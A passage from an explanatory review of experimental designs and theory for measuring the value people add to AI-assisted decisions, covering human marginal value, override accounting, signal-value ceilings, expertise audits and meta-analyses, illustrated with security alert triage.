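# How to measure what people add to AI-assisted decisions: experimental designs and their use in threat intelligence

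## What it means for a person to add something to an AI-assisted decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system scores a case or recommends an answer, and a person makes the final choice. Doctors read scans this way, judges consult risk scores before setting bail, and security teams use AI systems to sort alerts from their monitoring software. For example, a staff account logs in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning and copies several hundred files, which triggers an alert. The AI system scores the alert 91 out of 100, and an analyst must either close it or escalate it to the colleagues who investigate intrusions. She escalates it, and the investigators find an intruder.

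The correct decision does not show what the analyst did. She may have recognised the pattern from an earlier case, or she may have seen the 91 and pressed the button. Looking at more alerts does not resolve this. If a team is right on 84 alerts out of 100, the AI system may have been right on 84 while the analyst approved everything. Or the AI system may have been right on only 60, and the analyst corrected 24 of its errors without changing any of its correct answers.

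Laws and company policies tend to assume that the person adds something. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for effective human oversight. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. It urges readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

### Three arms and what to subtract from what

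A full comparison tests the same cases under three conditions, which experimenters call arms. In the human-alone arm, the person decides without the AI. In the AI-alone arm, the AI's output is the decision. In the human-with-AI arm, the person can see the AI's output while deciding. The AI-alone arm needs no participants, but it needs a rule that turns a score into a decision, such as "escalate at 70 or above". Researchers should set that rule beforehand, because a badly chosen cut-off makes the AI-alone arm perform worse and the person appear to add more than they do.

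Human marginal value is the score of the human-with-AI arm minus the score of the AI-alone arm on the same cases. Augmentation means that the human-with-AI arm scores higher than the human-alone arm. Synergy means that it scores higher than both the human-alone and AI-alone arms. Suppose the AI system is right on 80 of 100 alerts, the analyst alone on 70, and the analyst with the AI on 84. The analyst's marginal value is 4 points, and the AI augments her by 14 points. There is also synergy, because 84 is higher than both 70 and 80.

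Which figure matters depends on the choice a manager faces. A manager who employs analysts and is considering buying the AI system needs to know about augmentation. One who already runs the AI system and is deciding whether to keep an analyst on the queue needs to know the human marginal value. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept augmentation as a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, but add that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems mean synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express synergy as two inequalities: the final decisions must be more accurate than the AI's and more accurate than the person's. The first inequality means that human marginal value is positive, and the second means that there is augmentation.

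These quantities can differ widely in real data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. Campagner and colleagues tabulate readings by clinicians, including radiologists who examined knee scans and endoscopists who examined video clips of bowel lesions. The table compares two tasks from each source with the invented alerts. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give the differences in percentage points.

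| Task | Reported by | Human-alone | AI-alone | Human-with-AI | Human marginal value | Gain over human-alone | Gain over better single arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | invented | 70 | 80 | 84 | +4 | +14 | +4 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81 | 73 | 90 | +17 | +9 | +9 |
| Knee scans | Campagner and colleagues | 76 | 80 | 77 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
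| Bowel lesions | Campagner and colleagues | 77 | 73 | 80 | +7 | +3 | +3 |

Augmentation is 14 points for both the hotel reviews and the invented alerts, but the human marginal value is negative for the reviews and positive for the alerts. Without an AI-alone arm, the hotel task would have looked like a success, even though the AI would have done better alone. Most studies leave that arm out. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI from published experiments on generative AI. Only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

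### The override identity

The analyst added 4 points because she corrected 9 of the AI's 20 errors and changed 5 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, which left 84 right answers (80 + 9 − 5). A person makes a helpful override when they change a wrong AI answer to a right one, and a harmful override when they change a right AI answer to a wrong one.

This holds in general, and the proof takes three lines. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort decisions with two possible answers into four groups: the person follows a right recommendation, follows a wrong one, overrides a wrong one or overrides a right one. With each group as a share of all cases,

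AI-alone accuracy = followed and right + harmful overrides

human-with-AI accuracy = followed and right + helpful overrides

human marginal value = helpful overrides − harmful overrides

The last line is the second minus the first. In the example, the 75 right recommendations the analyst followed count toward both accuracies, so they cancel. The 11 errors she let through count toward neither, so they don't affect the difference.

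The identity does not include the human-alone score. An analyst who is less accurate than the AI on average can still add to it if she overrides it in the right cases. A team that stores the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer can calculate her marginal value without testing her alone.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Helpful overrides made up 9.7% of all decisions and harmful ones 20.8%, so the human marginal value was minus 11.1 percentage points and final accuracy was 63.9%. The experiment had no human-alone arm, so it can't show whether the advice augmented the participants.

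The same data show why harmful and helpful overrides need separate counts. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation, were right 66.9% of the time. They did better because they followed the AI more, and it was right three times out of four, but they were no better at catching its errors. Harmful overrides fell from 24.2% to 17.0% of decisions, and helpful ones fell from 10.9% to 8.9%, although this second drop is small enough to be due to chance.

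In the 1,548 knee scan readings that Campagner and colleagues tabulate, the radiologists made 203 helpful overrides and 249 harmful ones. Those 46 additional harmful overrides made the radiologists 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI.

All this assumes that every decision is simply right or wrong and that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true in security work. Suppose a missed intrusion does as much harm as twenty false alarms. If the analyst's 9 helpful overrides each dismissed a false alarm, and her 5 harmful ones each dismissed a real intrusion, she prevented 9 units of harm and caused 100. Her overrides raised accuracy but left the company worse off. To account for this, we can subtract the value of the AI's decision from the value of hers in each case she overrode, add up the differences, and divide by the total number of cases.

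### Information, use and presence

Researchers who ask what a person adds may mean different things. One is the information the person has. Suppose an analyst reviewing another alert for a login from abroad knows that the account's owner is at a trade fair in that country, and the AI system's data doesn't include this fact. This is private information, and its value is how much the best possible use of it could improve the decision.

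Having useful information is different from using it. If she looks at a score of 91, doubts herself and escalates anyway, she had the information to correct an error but didn't use it. Human marginal value, scored on accuracy, measures the use people make of their information. It can be zero because the person knew nothing that the AI lacked, or because she knew a lot but deferred to the AI, and a manager can't tell which from the figure alone. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to give people information or withhold it.

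Having a person in the process also has effects even if that person never changes a decision. The analyst takes several minutes over each alert and tires towards the end of a shift. A head of department may agree to seize a laptop if she recommends it, but not if only the software does. Some effects are legal. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law ties certain rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a person's involvement can change a decision's legal status without changing its content. Measuring these effects requires comparing the process with and without the person, and recording time, effort and acceptance as well as accuracy.

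Agreement rates, which many studies report, capture none of these. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten cases in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows its advice on seven. The agreement rate is 70% whichever three cases the person overrides, but final accuracy is 100% if the AI was wrong on all three and 40% if it was right on all three. Related measures have the same weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction", how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. It treats both as descriptions of behaviour that leave open whether the behaviour was appropriate. The number of overrides doesn't show this either. The invented analyst made 14, and 14 overrides of an AI that is right on 80 alerts can result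 in anywhere from 66 correct decisions, if all are harmful, to 94, if all are helpful.

Trust ratings measure a person's contribution even less directly. A trust questionnaire records an attitude to the system as a whole, whereas people contribute to individual decisions. People short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also note that users who simply follow a very accurate system will score well, which does not show that they can tell its good advice from its bad. Their review covers 22 studies that measured this ability objectively, but even these had not settled on common measures. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, had already called for common frameworks after surveying more than 100 papers.

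### What a fair comparison needs

Every score above depends on a reference standard, the answer against which researchers score decisions. It may be a later outcome, such as the finding of a forensic investigation, or the verdict of an expert panel. Mishra and colleagues had three independent car experts judge each listing without seeing the AI's advice or the sales platform's own price rating. Experts who have seen the AI's answer may shift their judgement towards it, which raises the AI-alone score and causes some helpful overrides to be counted as harmful. Panel members may also lack relevant knowledge. If they have never heard of the trade fair, they may mark the analyst's correct closure as an error. For many alerts, the outcome is never known because nobody investigates what an analyst has closed.

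If analysts are free to choose when to consult the AI, they may do so mostly on hard alerts, and simply comparing alerts handled with and without it would then make the AI look harmful. Randomly assigning people or cases to each group prevents this bias because the groups then differ only by chance in everything except the AI, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

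In a between-participant design, each person works in only one arm. Nothing carries over between arms, but differences in skill between people add noise, so the study needs many participants. In a within-participant design, each person works in several arms and is compared with herself. This takes fewer participants, but she may remember a case she has already seen or change her habits after using the AI. One study can combine the two designs. Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays, which made the display a between-participant factor. The within-participant factor was whether the AI's photograph-based and specification-based verdicts on a listing agreed, and every participant judged listings of both kinds.

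In a common within-participant design, participants give their own answer, see the AI's, and then give a final answer. All seven clinical datasets in Campagner and colleagues come from studies of this kind, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a similar step-by-step procedure. The design lets researchers see each change of mind. Without the first answer, they couldn't tell an analyst who independently reached the AI's conclusion from one who copied it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the design to define four outcomes for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, based on which of them was right at first and whether the person then switched.

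When a study did not record people's answers before they saw the AI's advice, researchers can estimate the advice's influence by comparing separate groups. For each case, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the share of people in a group without AI who disagreed with the AI's recommendation, then calculates how much of that disagreement disappears in the group that saw it. The result describes groups and cannot identify which people changed their minds.

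Requiring a first answer also changes the decision process being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workplaces have no such step, and that people may stick to their first answer. A second look can also improve or worsen a decision by itself. In one of the clinical datasets, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. In 26 of 288 readings, the doctor's first answer agreed with the AI's, but the doctor then changed it. Sixteen of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. An analyst who sees the AI's score as soon as an alert opens follows a different procedure, so a marginal value measured with a compulsory first answer may not apply to her.

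### A contribution to a particular system

Human marginal value is a difference from the AI-alone arm, so it applies only to one AI system at one date. For example, the supplier of the alert scorer might release a version that is right on 95 of the same 100 alerts, leaving only 5 errors to correct. If the analyst catches 2 of them and still changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, her value falls from plus 4 to minus 3, even though her knowledge and habits haven't changed. Her value could also rise if the new version fails on exactly the kind of case she understands.

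In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings about earlier AI systems may not hold for newer ones. Wilson and colleagues infer from the 2024 pooling that better models may lead to poorer combined results. That inference comes from comparing different experiments, so upgrading the model within a single workplace could have a different effect. A reported human marginal value means little without the name and version of the model, its instructions, the cut-off that turned scores into decisions, and the dates of the cases. Mishra and colleagues report most of these details for their used-car study. They ran GPT-5.1 at its least random setting, with a published prompt, on listings collected in June 2026. Their result of minus 11.1 points describes that system and those participants, so a team that changes its model would have to measure again.

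## Theory: how much a person could add at best

To separate what a person knows from how well she uses it, researchers calculate the most that anyone could have gained from her information. They replace her in the calculation with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how common each outcome is and how reliable each piece of information is, and who always picks the action with the best expected result.

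### The value of a signal

A signal is any observation relevant to the outcome, such as an AI system's score or an analyst's knowledge of who is travelling. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's value as how much lower an ideal decision-maker's expected loss is when she sees the signal than when she makes the best single decision for all cases.

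In this example, 10 of 100 alerts are real intrusions. Closing an alert for a real intrusion counts as a loss of 20 units, and escalating a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The AI system flags 40 alerts, including all 10 intrusions. The analyst knows which staff are travelling. Travel explains 36 of the 90 false alarms, including 12 of the 30 that the AI flagged, and none of the intrusions involves a traveller's account.

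| Information | Best rule | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Escalate everything | 90 | 0 |
| AI's flag | Escalate flagged alerts | 30 | 60 |
| Analyst's travel knowledge | Escalate all but travellers | 54 | 36 |
| Both | Escalate flagged alerts, except travellers | 18 | 72 |

Amin and colleagues write v(A) for the value of the AI's signal, v(H) for the person's and v(A,H) for both together. The AI's marginal value to someone who already has her own information is

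v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H) = 72 − 36 = 36

Exchanging the two gives the person's marginal value to someone who already has the AI:

v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A) = 72 − 60 = 12

This second quantity, measured here in cost per 100 alerts, is the most value a person could add to the AI. This holds only if the AI-alone arm applies the best possible rule to the AI's output.

Real people fall short of the ideal. For squared error and some other common ways of scoring estimates, Amin and colleagues prove that the gain a person gets from the AI equals v(A|H) minus a penalty, the extra loss from using the two signals imperfectly. The same steps, starting from the AI alone, give

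human marginal value = v(H|A) − penalty for imperfect use

A negative human marginal value therefore means that the penalty was larger than the worth of whatever the person knew.

### Substitutes and complements

In the alert example, the two signals are worth 60 and 36 separately but only 72 together. Economists call such signals substitutes. The AI has already dismissed 24 of the 36 false alarms that the analyst could dismiss using her travel knowledge, even though that knowledge has nothing to do with how the AI works.

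Signals can also be complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the ill and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and their errors are independent. Among a million patients, each flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a patient flagged by one has a 6.5% chance of being ill if the other's result is unknown. Both flag 490 of the ill but only about 100 of the healthy, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above, say, 50%, neither signal would ever change a decision by itself, so each alone has no value, but together they would justify treating the patients flagged by both.

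Serious intrusions are rare too, so an analyst whose judgement alone would never justify shutting down a server might still change the decision when the AI agrees with her. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. So neither a test of the analyst alone nor the AI's benchmark score can establish what she could add to the AI.

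### The ceiling for two independent cues

A standard model from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers tell signals from noise, gives an upper limit on how much a person could add. It assumes that half of all alerts are threats and that the AI condenses each alert into one number, called a cue. The cues for threats and for harmless alerts each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A cue with a d′ of 0 is useless, and a larger d′ separates threats from harmless alerts better. With the cut-off midway between the means, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

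The person has a cue of her own, and within each class its errors are independent of the AI's. With both cues scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ideal decision-maker multiplies each by its own d′ and adds the results, which ranks alerts by how strongly the evidence favours a threat. The mean of this sum is higher for threats than for harmless alerts by dA² + dH², where dA is the AI's d′ and dH the person's. The variance of the sum is also dA² + dH². Dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation gives

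combined d′ = √(dA² + dH²)

| AI's d′ | Person's d′ | AI alone | Person alone | Best use of both | Most the person can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 59.9% | 84.9% | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 94.3% | 1.0 point |

Because the formula squares each d′, a person whose d′ is half the AI's contributes a quarter as much to the sum. An analyst who, working alone, is right on 69.1% of alerts can raise the accuracy of an AI that is right on 84.1% by at most 2.7 percentage points. If the supplier improves the AI to a d′ of 3, the most she can add falls to 1 point.

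These figures assume that the analyst sees the AI's score. If she sees only its verdict, threat or harmless, the ceiling at a d′ of 1 drops from 86.8% to 84.8%, because she can no longer tell the AI's close calls, where her own cue could change the decision, from its clear ones. In 10,000 alerts, an ideal analyst who sees only the verdict would make about 193 helpful overrides and 127 harmful ones. An analyst can make many harmful overrides even when she uses weak information perfectly, so their number alone is not evidence of bad judgment.

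### What correlation changes

Cues are correlated when they tend to err in the same direction on the same cases, as they will if the analyst and the AI read the same logs. With a correlation of ρ within each class, the formula becomes

combined d′² = (dA² + dH² − 2ρ·dA·dH) / (1 − ρ²)

For an AI with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors lowers the ceiling from 86.8% to 84.7%. At 0.5 the ceiling is 84.1%, the same as the AI achieves alone, as happens when the AI already has all the person's evidence plus more of its own. A correlation of −0.3, where the two tend to err in opposite directions, raises the ceiling to 90.4%. The ceiling also rises again above 0.5, because an ideal decision-maker could use the person's cue to estimate the shared error and subtract it, but no analyst is likely to do that.

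Overlap also makes mistakes more likely. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of her own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. She counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident in what it suggests. Economists call this error correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people made it, including one with radiologists.

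In their model, the person and the AI each draw on a common pool of small cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that she already has. AI assistance always improves her estimates if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes them worse if the overlap is above one half. Suppose the overlap is two-thirds and her own information has the same precision (the inverse of the error variance) as the general knowledge available before anyone looks at the case. She then does worse with the AI than alone until the AI's precision reaches two-thirds of hers, and the AI does better without her once its precision passes about 1.1 times hers. The combination beats both only between those values. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a person with real private information can have a negative marginal value.

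### Estimating the ceiling from existing records

A team can't observe everything an analyst knows, but it can record her decisions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reason that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Their measure, agent-complementary information value, is how much the best achievable payoff rises when a new signal is added to one party's decisions. To find what people could add to an AI system, researchers start with the AI's predictions and add the people's decisions as the new signal.

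The calculation needs past cases with known outcomes. Researchers train one statistical model to predict the outcome from the AI's output, and a second to predict it from the AI's output and the person's decision. For each case, they choose the action that each model's prediction favours, score both actions against the real outcome, and average the difference in scores. They have to test the models on cases not used in training, or chance patterns will look like human knowledge. The result can fall below v(H|A) because the person's decisions don't reflect facts that the person knew but never acted on.

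Guo and colleagues applied the measure to a public collection of chest X-rays. They compared the predictions of five image models with radiologists' written reports, using the results of two blood tests as the outcome. The reports contained information about the outcome that each model's predictions lacked, and vice versa. But the radiologists were not trying to predict blood test results, so the result shows what a statistical model can extract from their reports, not how well they decide.

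Their second dataset came from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Guo and colleagues estimated the total value of the available information, which consisted of the AI's predictions, the people's judgements and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of that value and unaided human judgements about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's prediction carried about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

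A third dataset shows how well the measure predicts real gains. It contains 34,783 predictions that 1,088 people made on four tasks before and after seeing an AI's advice. Guo and colleagues measured how much the AI could add to people's own predictions and compared that with how much people's squared error actually fell.

| Task | Estimated value of the AI's information | Actual fall in squared error |
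|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the measure predicts the improvement. It ranks the top two tasks correctly but reverses Census and Cities, and four tasks is a small sample. On every task, people realised less than two-fifths of the estimated value.

They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The two AI systems tested were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the experimenters had made unintelligible to participants, so its predictions gave them more information they lacked. That system reduced participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 5.96. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, even though they had designed the task to produce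 it.

### Auditing for expertise

A simpler question is whether people know anything that the AI's data lack. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's doesn't answer it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two quantities. An algorithm measures the first precisely but has no access to the second. An expert notices only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent. The algorithm can be much more accurate, yet the expert's prediction still contains information about the second quantity that no algorithm could get from the first.

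Their test looks for such information by swapping predictions:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled record.
4. Repeat many times, and note how often a shuffled record does as well as the real one.

If the expert uses only the recorded data, she can't tell the two cases in a pair apart, so swapping her judgments on them should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If her actual judgments are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions, she must be using information outside that data.

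Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk calculated from nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated each decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time by this standard. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of those who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%.

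Although the doctors seem to add nothing on accuracy, they could tell apart patients with identical data. In 1,000 pairs of such patients, swapping the two decisions increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the rest. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffled records of the decisions did as well as the real one. The doctors may have known, for example, who was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

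The result also holds no matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A swap matters only when one patient in the pair needed admission, the other didn't, and the doctors admitted just one of them. A harmful swap therefore always adds one missed patient and one needless admission.

The audit can show that people have extra information, but it does not measure how much that information is worth. As a rough estimate from the counts, swapping half of the pairs at random would add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. This estimate reflects how well doctors distinguished patients with identical data, and a hospital would still have to find a way to combine their knowledge with the score. A small sample can miss real expertise, so failing the audit does not prove that people lack it. When the AI uses thousands of data fields, hardly any two cases match.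 Alur and colleagues note that researchers can instead pair cases by the AI's prediction, which tests whether people add information to that particular system.

Alur and colleagues also assume that decisions do not affect outcomes, which is often false. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the audit to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change what happens to students. The adapted audit tests whether an adviser's actions are related to a student's later results after accounting for the administrative data. Advisers who use private knowledge to choose whom to help should produce such a relation. But help that benefits every student equally would also produce one, even if advisers gave it at random, so the relation is necessary for expert targeting but not enough to prove it.

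### Measuring influence instead of improvement

Another line of work asks how much of the final decision comes from the person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, base their answer on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is zero when an action is certain and, with two possible actions, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. Their measure is

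responsibility = uncertainty about the final action once the AI's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the final action beforehand

The analyst's responsibility is 0 if she approves whatever the AI recommends, because the AI's output then fully predicts the action, and 1 if her actions are unrelated to the AI's output.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a schematic weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They found that human responsibility is often low even when people have major functions, and argue that policies requiring a human in the loop can therefore be misleading. In the earlier signal detection example, an ideal analyst with a d′ of 1, shown only the verdicts of an AI with a d′ of 2, would override about 3 alerts in 100. Her responsibility would be about 0.2, even though she has full authority and uses her information perfectly.

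The measure does not show whether the person's influence improves decisions. Suppose an AI recommends escalating half of all alerts, and an analyst overrides 14 in 100 recommendations, at the same rate whether the AI recommends escalating or not. Her responsibility is 0.58 whether all 14 overrides are helpful or all 14 are harmful. An analyst who ignores the AI and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. An analyst who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends scores 0, because every action can still be predicted from the AI's output. The measure can help detect an analyst who approves whatever the AI recommends, but a high value is not evidence of a useful contribution.

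The measure is also an average over many decisions made under constant conditions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, developed three further measures for past events. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, recorded participants' own sense of responsibility separately from the responsibility they actually took on.

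### When a wrong answer counts as an error

The penalty for imperfect use is a shortfall from the best decision available, so measuring it requires knowing what that decision was. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that experimenters can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out a better one. In most experiments, this means telling them three things:

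- **The payoff:** what each combination of action and outcome earns or costs. If a missed intrusion costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being real. She is right to escalate one with a 20% chance, even though four out of five such alerts turn out to be harmless.
- **The prior:** how common each outcome is. The rare-disease example shows how little a flag can mean when the condition is rare.
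- **The signal:** how the information on the screen relates to the outcome. A score of 91 out of 100 might be a probability, a rank among the day's alerts or an arbitrary number.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants learn that an AI's predictions of delays are 80% accurate, and they see a confidence figure for each prediction. The researchers don't tell them how often flights are late, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which way the AI predicted. When participants follow wrong advice, the researchers conclude that they rely on the AI too much, but no one could have worked out from these instructions when to follow it.

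Real studies often have the same gap. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that participants could not be sure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so in only some of their conditions. Another 4 reported too little to tell. In 7 of the 39, participants were scored by the same rule that determined their pay. Many familiar claims about people trusting AI too much or too little date from this period, though newer experiments may do better.

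Despite this criticism, an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI can still show that the AI changed their accuracy, and human marginal value is still a valid difference between two scores. But the criticism does mean that the experimenters can't conclude that participants reasoned badly.

On a well-defined task, an analyst can fall short of the best possible performance in four ways. They may start with the wrong idea of how common intrusions are, misread the display, give the new evidence too much or too little weight, or reach a sound estimate and then choose the wrong action. These errors have different remedies. Better training data on base rates would help with the first, and a clearer screen would help with the second. Telling the four apart usually requires asking analysts for more than a decision, such as a probability estimate.

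### Whether the ideal suits working people

Analysts do not calculate probabilities for each alert, and some researchers doubt that a perfectly rational decision-maker is a sensible standard for them. Hullman and colleagues reply that they use this ideal to define what a shortfall is and don't expect people to meet it. They ask anyone who rejects it to justify another standard with equal care. Guo and colleagues add that the upper limit holds however people think.

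The ceiling is the most a person could add, not a forecast of what they will add. People in the deepfake study captured less than half of the value the AI's predictions already contained, so a manager who expected people to reach the ceiling would be disappointed. The ceiling is most useful when it is low, because it then rules out large gains from training people to use the AI. If an analyst could add at most 0.7 points, such training can't add 5 points, and she would need new information to add that much.

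Even a low estimate needs checking. The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how signals and outcomes are related, but a real team has to infer this from limited records, and a crude statistical model can fail to capture information in the analyst's decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their estimates with three kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks.

The harder problem is deciding whose payoff to use. Doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one. Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether one signal is more valuable than another under every reasonable payoff. This test can show which of two AI systems gives people more useful information, but it doesn't give a single figure for what a person adds. Hullman and colleagues recommend first finding out what people are trying to achieve, then building that payoff into a later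 experiment. An analyst whose employer punishes only missed intrusions has good reason to escalate every doubtful alert, but a researcher who scores her on accuracy will mistake this for poor judgement.

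## Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and both together

The ceiling is how well an ideal decision-maker could do with an analyst's information. Experimenters measure what real people add by giving them the same cases as the AI and comparing the scores.

### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. One experiment may measure accuracy and another the quality of an essay, so researchers convert the results to a common scale, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

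For their October 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the numbers. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed and report an experiment on generative AI that scored people both alone and with AI. An AI-alone score was optional, so the collection fairly represents what researchers in this field choose to measure. Only 54 of its 451 experiments have an AI-alone arm.

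The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers mostly older kinds of AI. It includes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which had to report all three arms to be included. The table gives the average result of the human-with-AI arm in both collections.

| Collection | Compared with | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
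|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Human-alone | 1,955 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| 2026 | Better single arm | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| 2024 | Human-alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| 2024 | Better single arm | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, both collections show augmentation but not synergy. However, 397 of the 451 newer experiments can't show whether people improved on the AI.

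The −0.35 comes from a small part of the literature, which may be untypical because researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. Results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The average shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst. Smaller experiments report larger gains over human-alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The automated method may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent from another developer agreed with 83% of the full-text decisions to include or exclude a paper.

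### Who was stronger alone

The 2024 average combines opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

These two figures measure different things. When the AI alone does better than people alone, the difference between the combination and the AI is human marginal value, so −0.54 means that people made the AI's decisions worse on average. When people alone do better, the combination is compared with them, and the difference is how much the AI adds. People's own marginal value must then be larger than that gain, because the AI alone scored lower than they did. The overall average is negative because of the tasks on which the AI was already ahead, so it doesn't show that people usually contribute nothing. Better models will put more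 tasks in that group.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to be stronger or weaker than the AI, and the tasks in the two groups may differ in other ways. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that researchers told participants whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 result, so the experiments may also have given people little chance to improve.

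How people and AI divide the work may also matter. In the 2026 collection, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

### Why the better of two arms is a biased yardstick

Comparing the human-AI combination with either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher, makes the combination look worse than it is, because the higher score is often partly due to luck.

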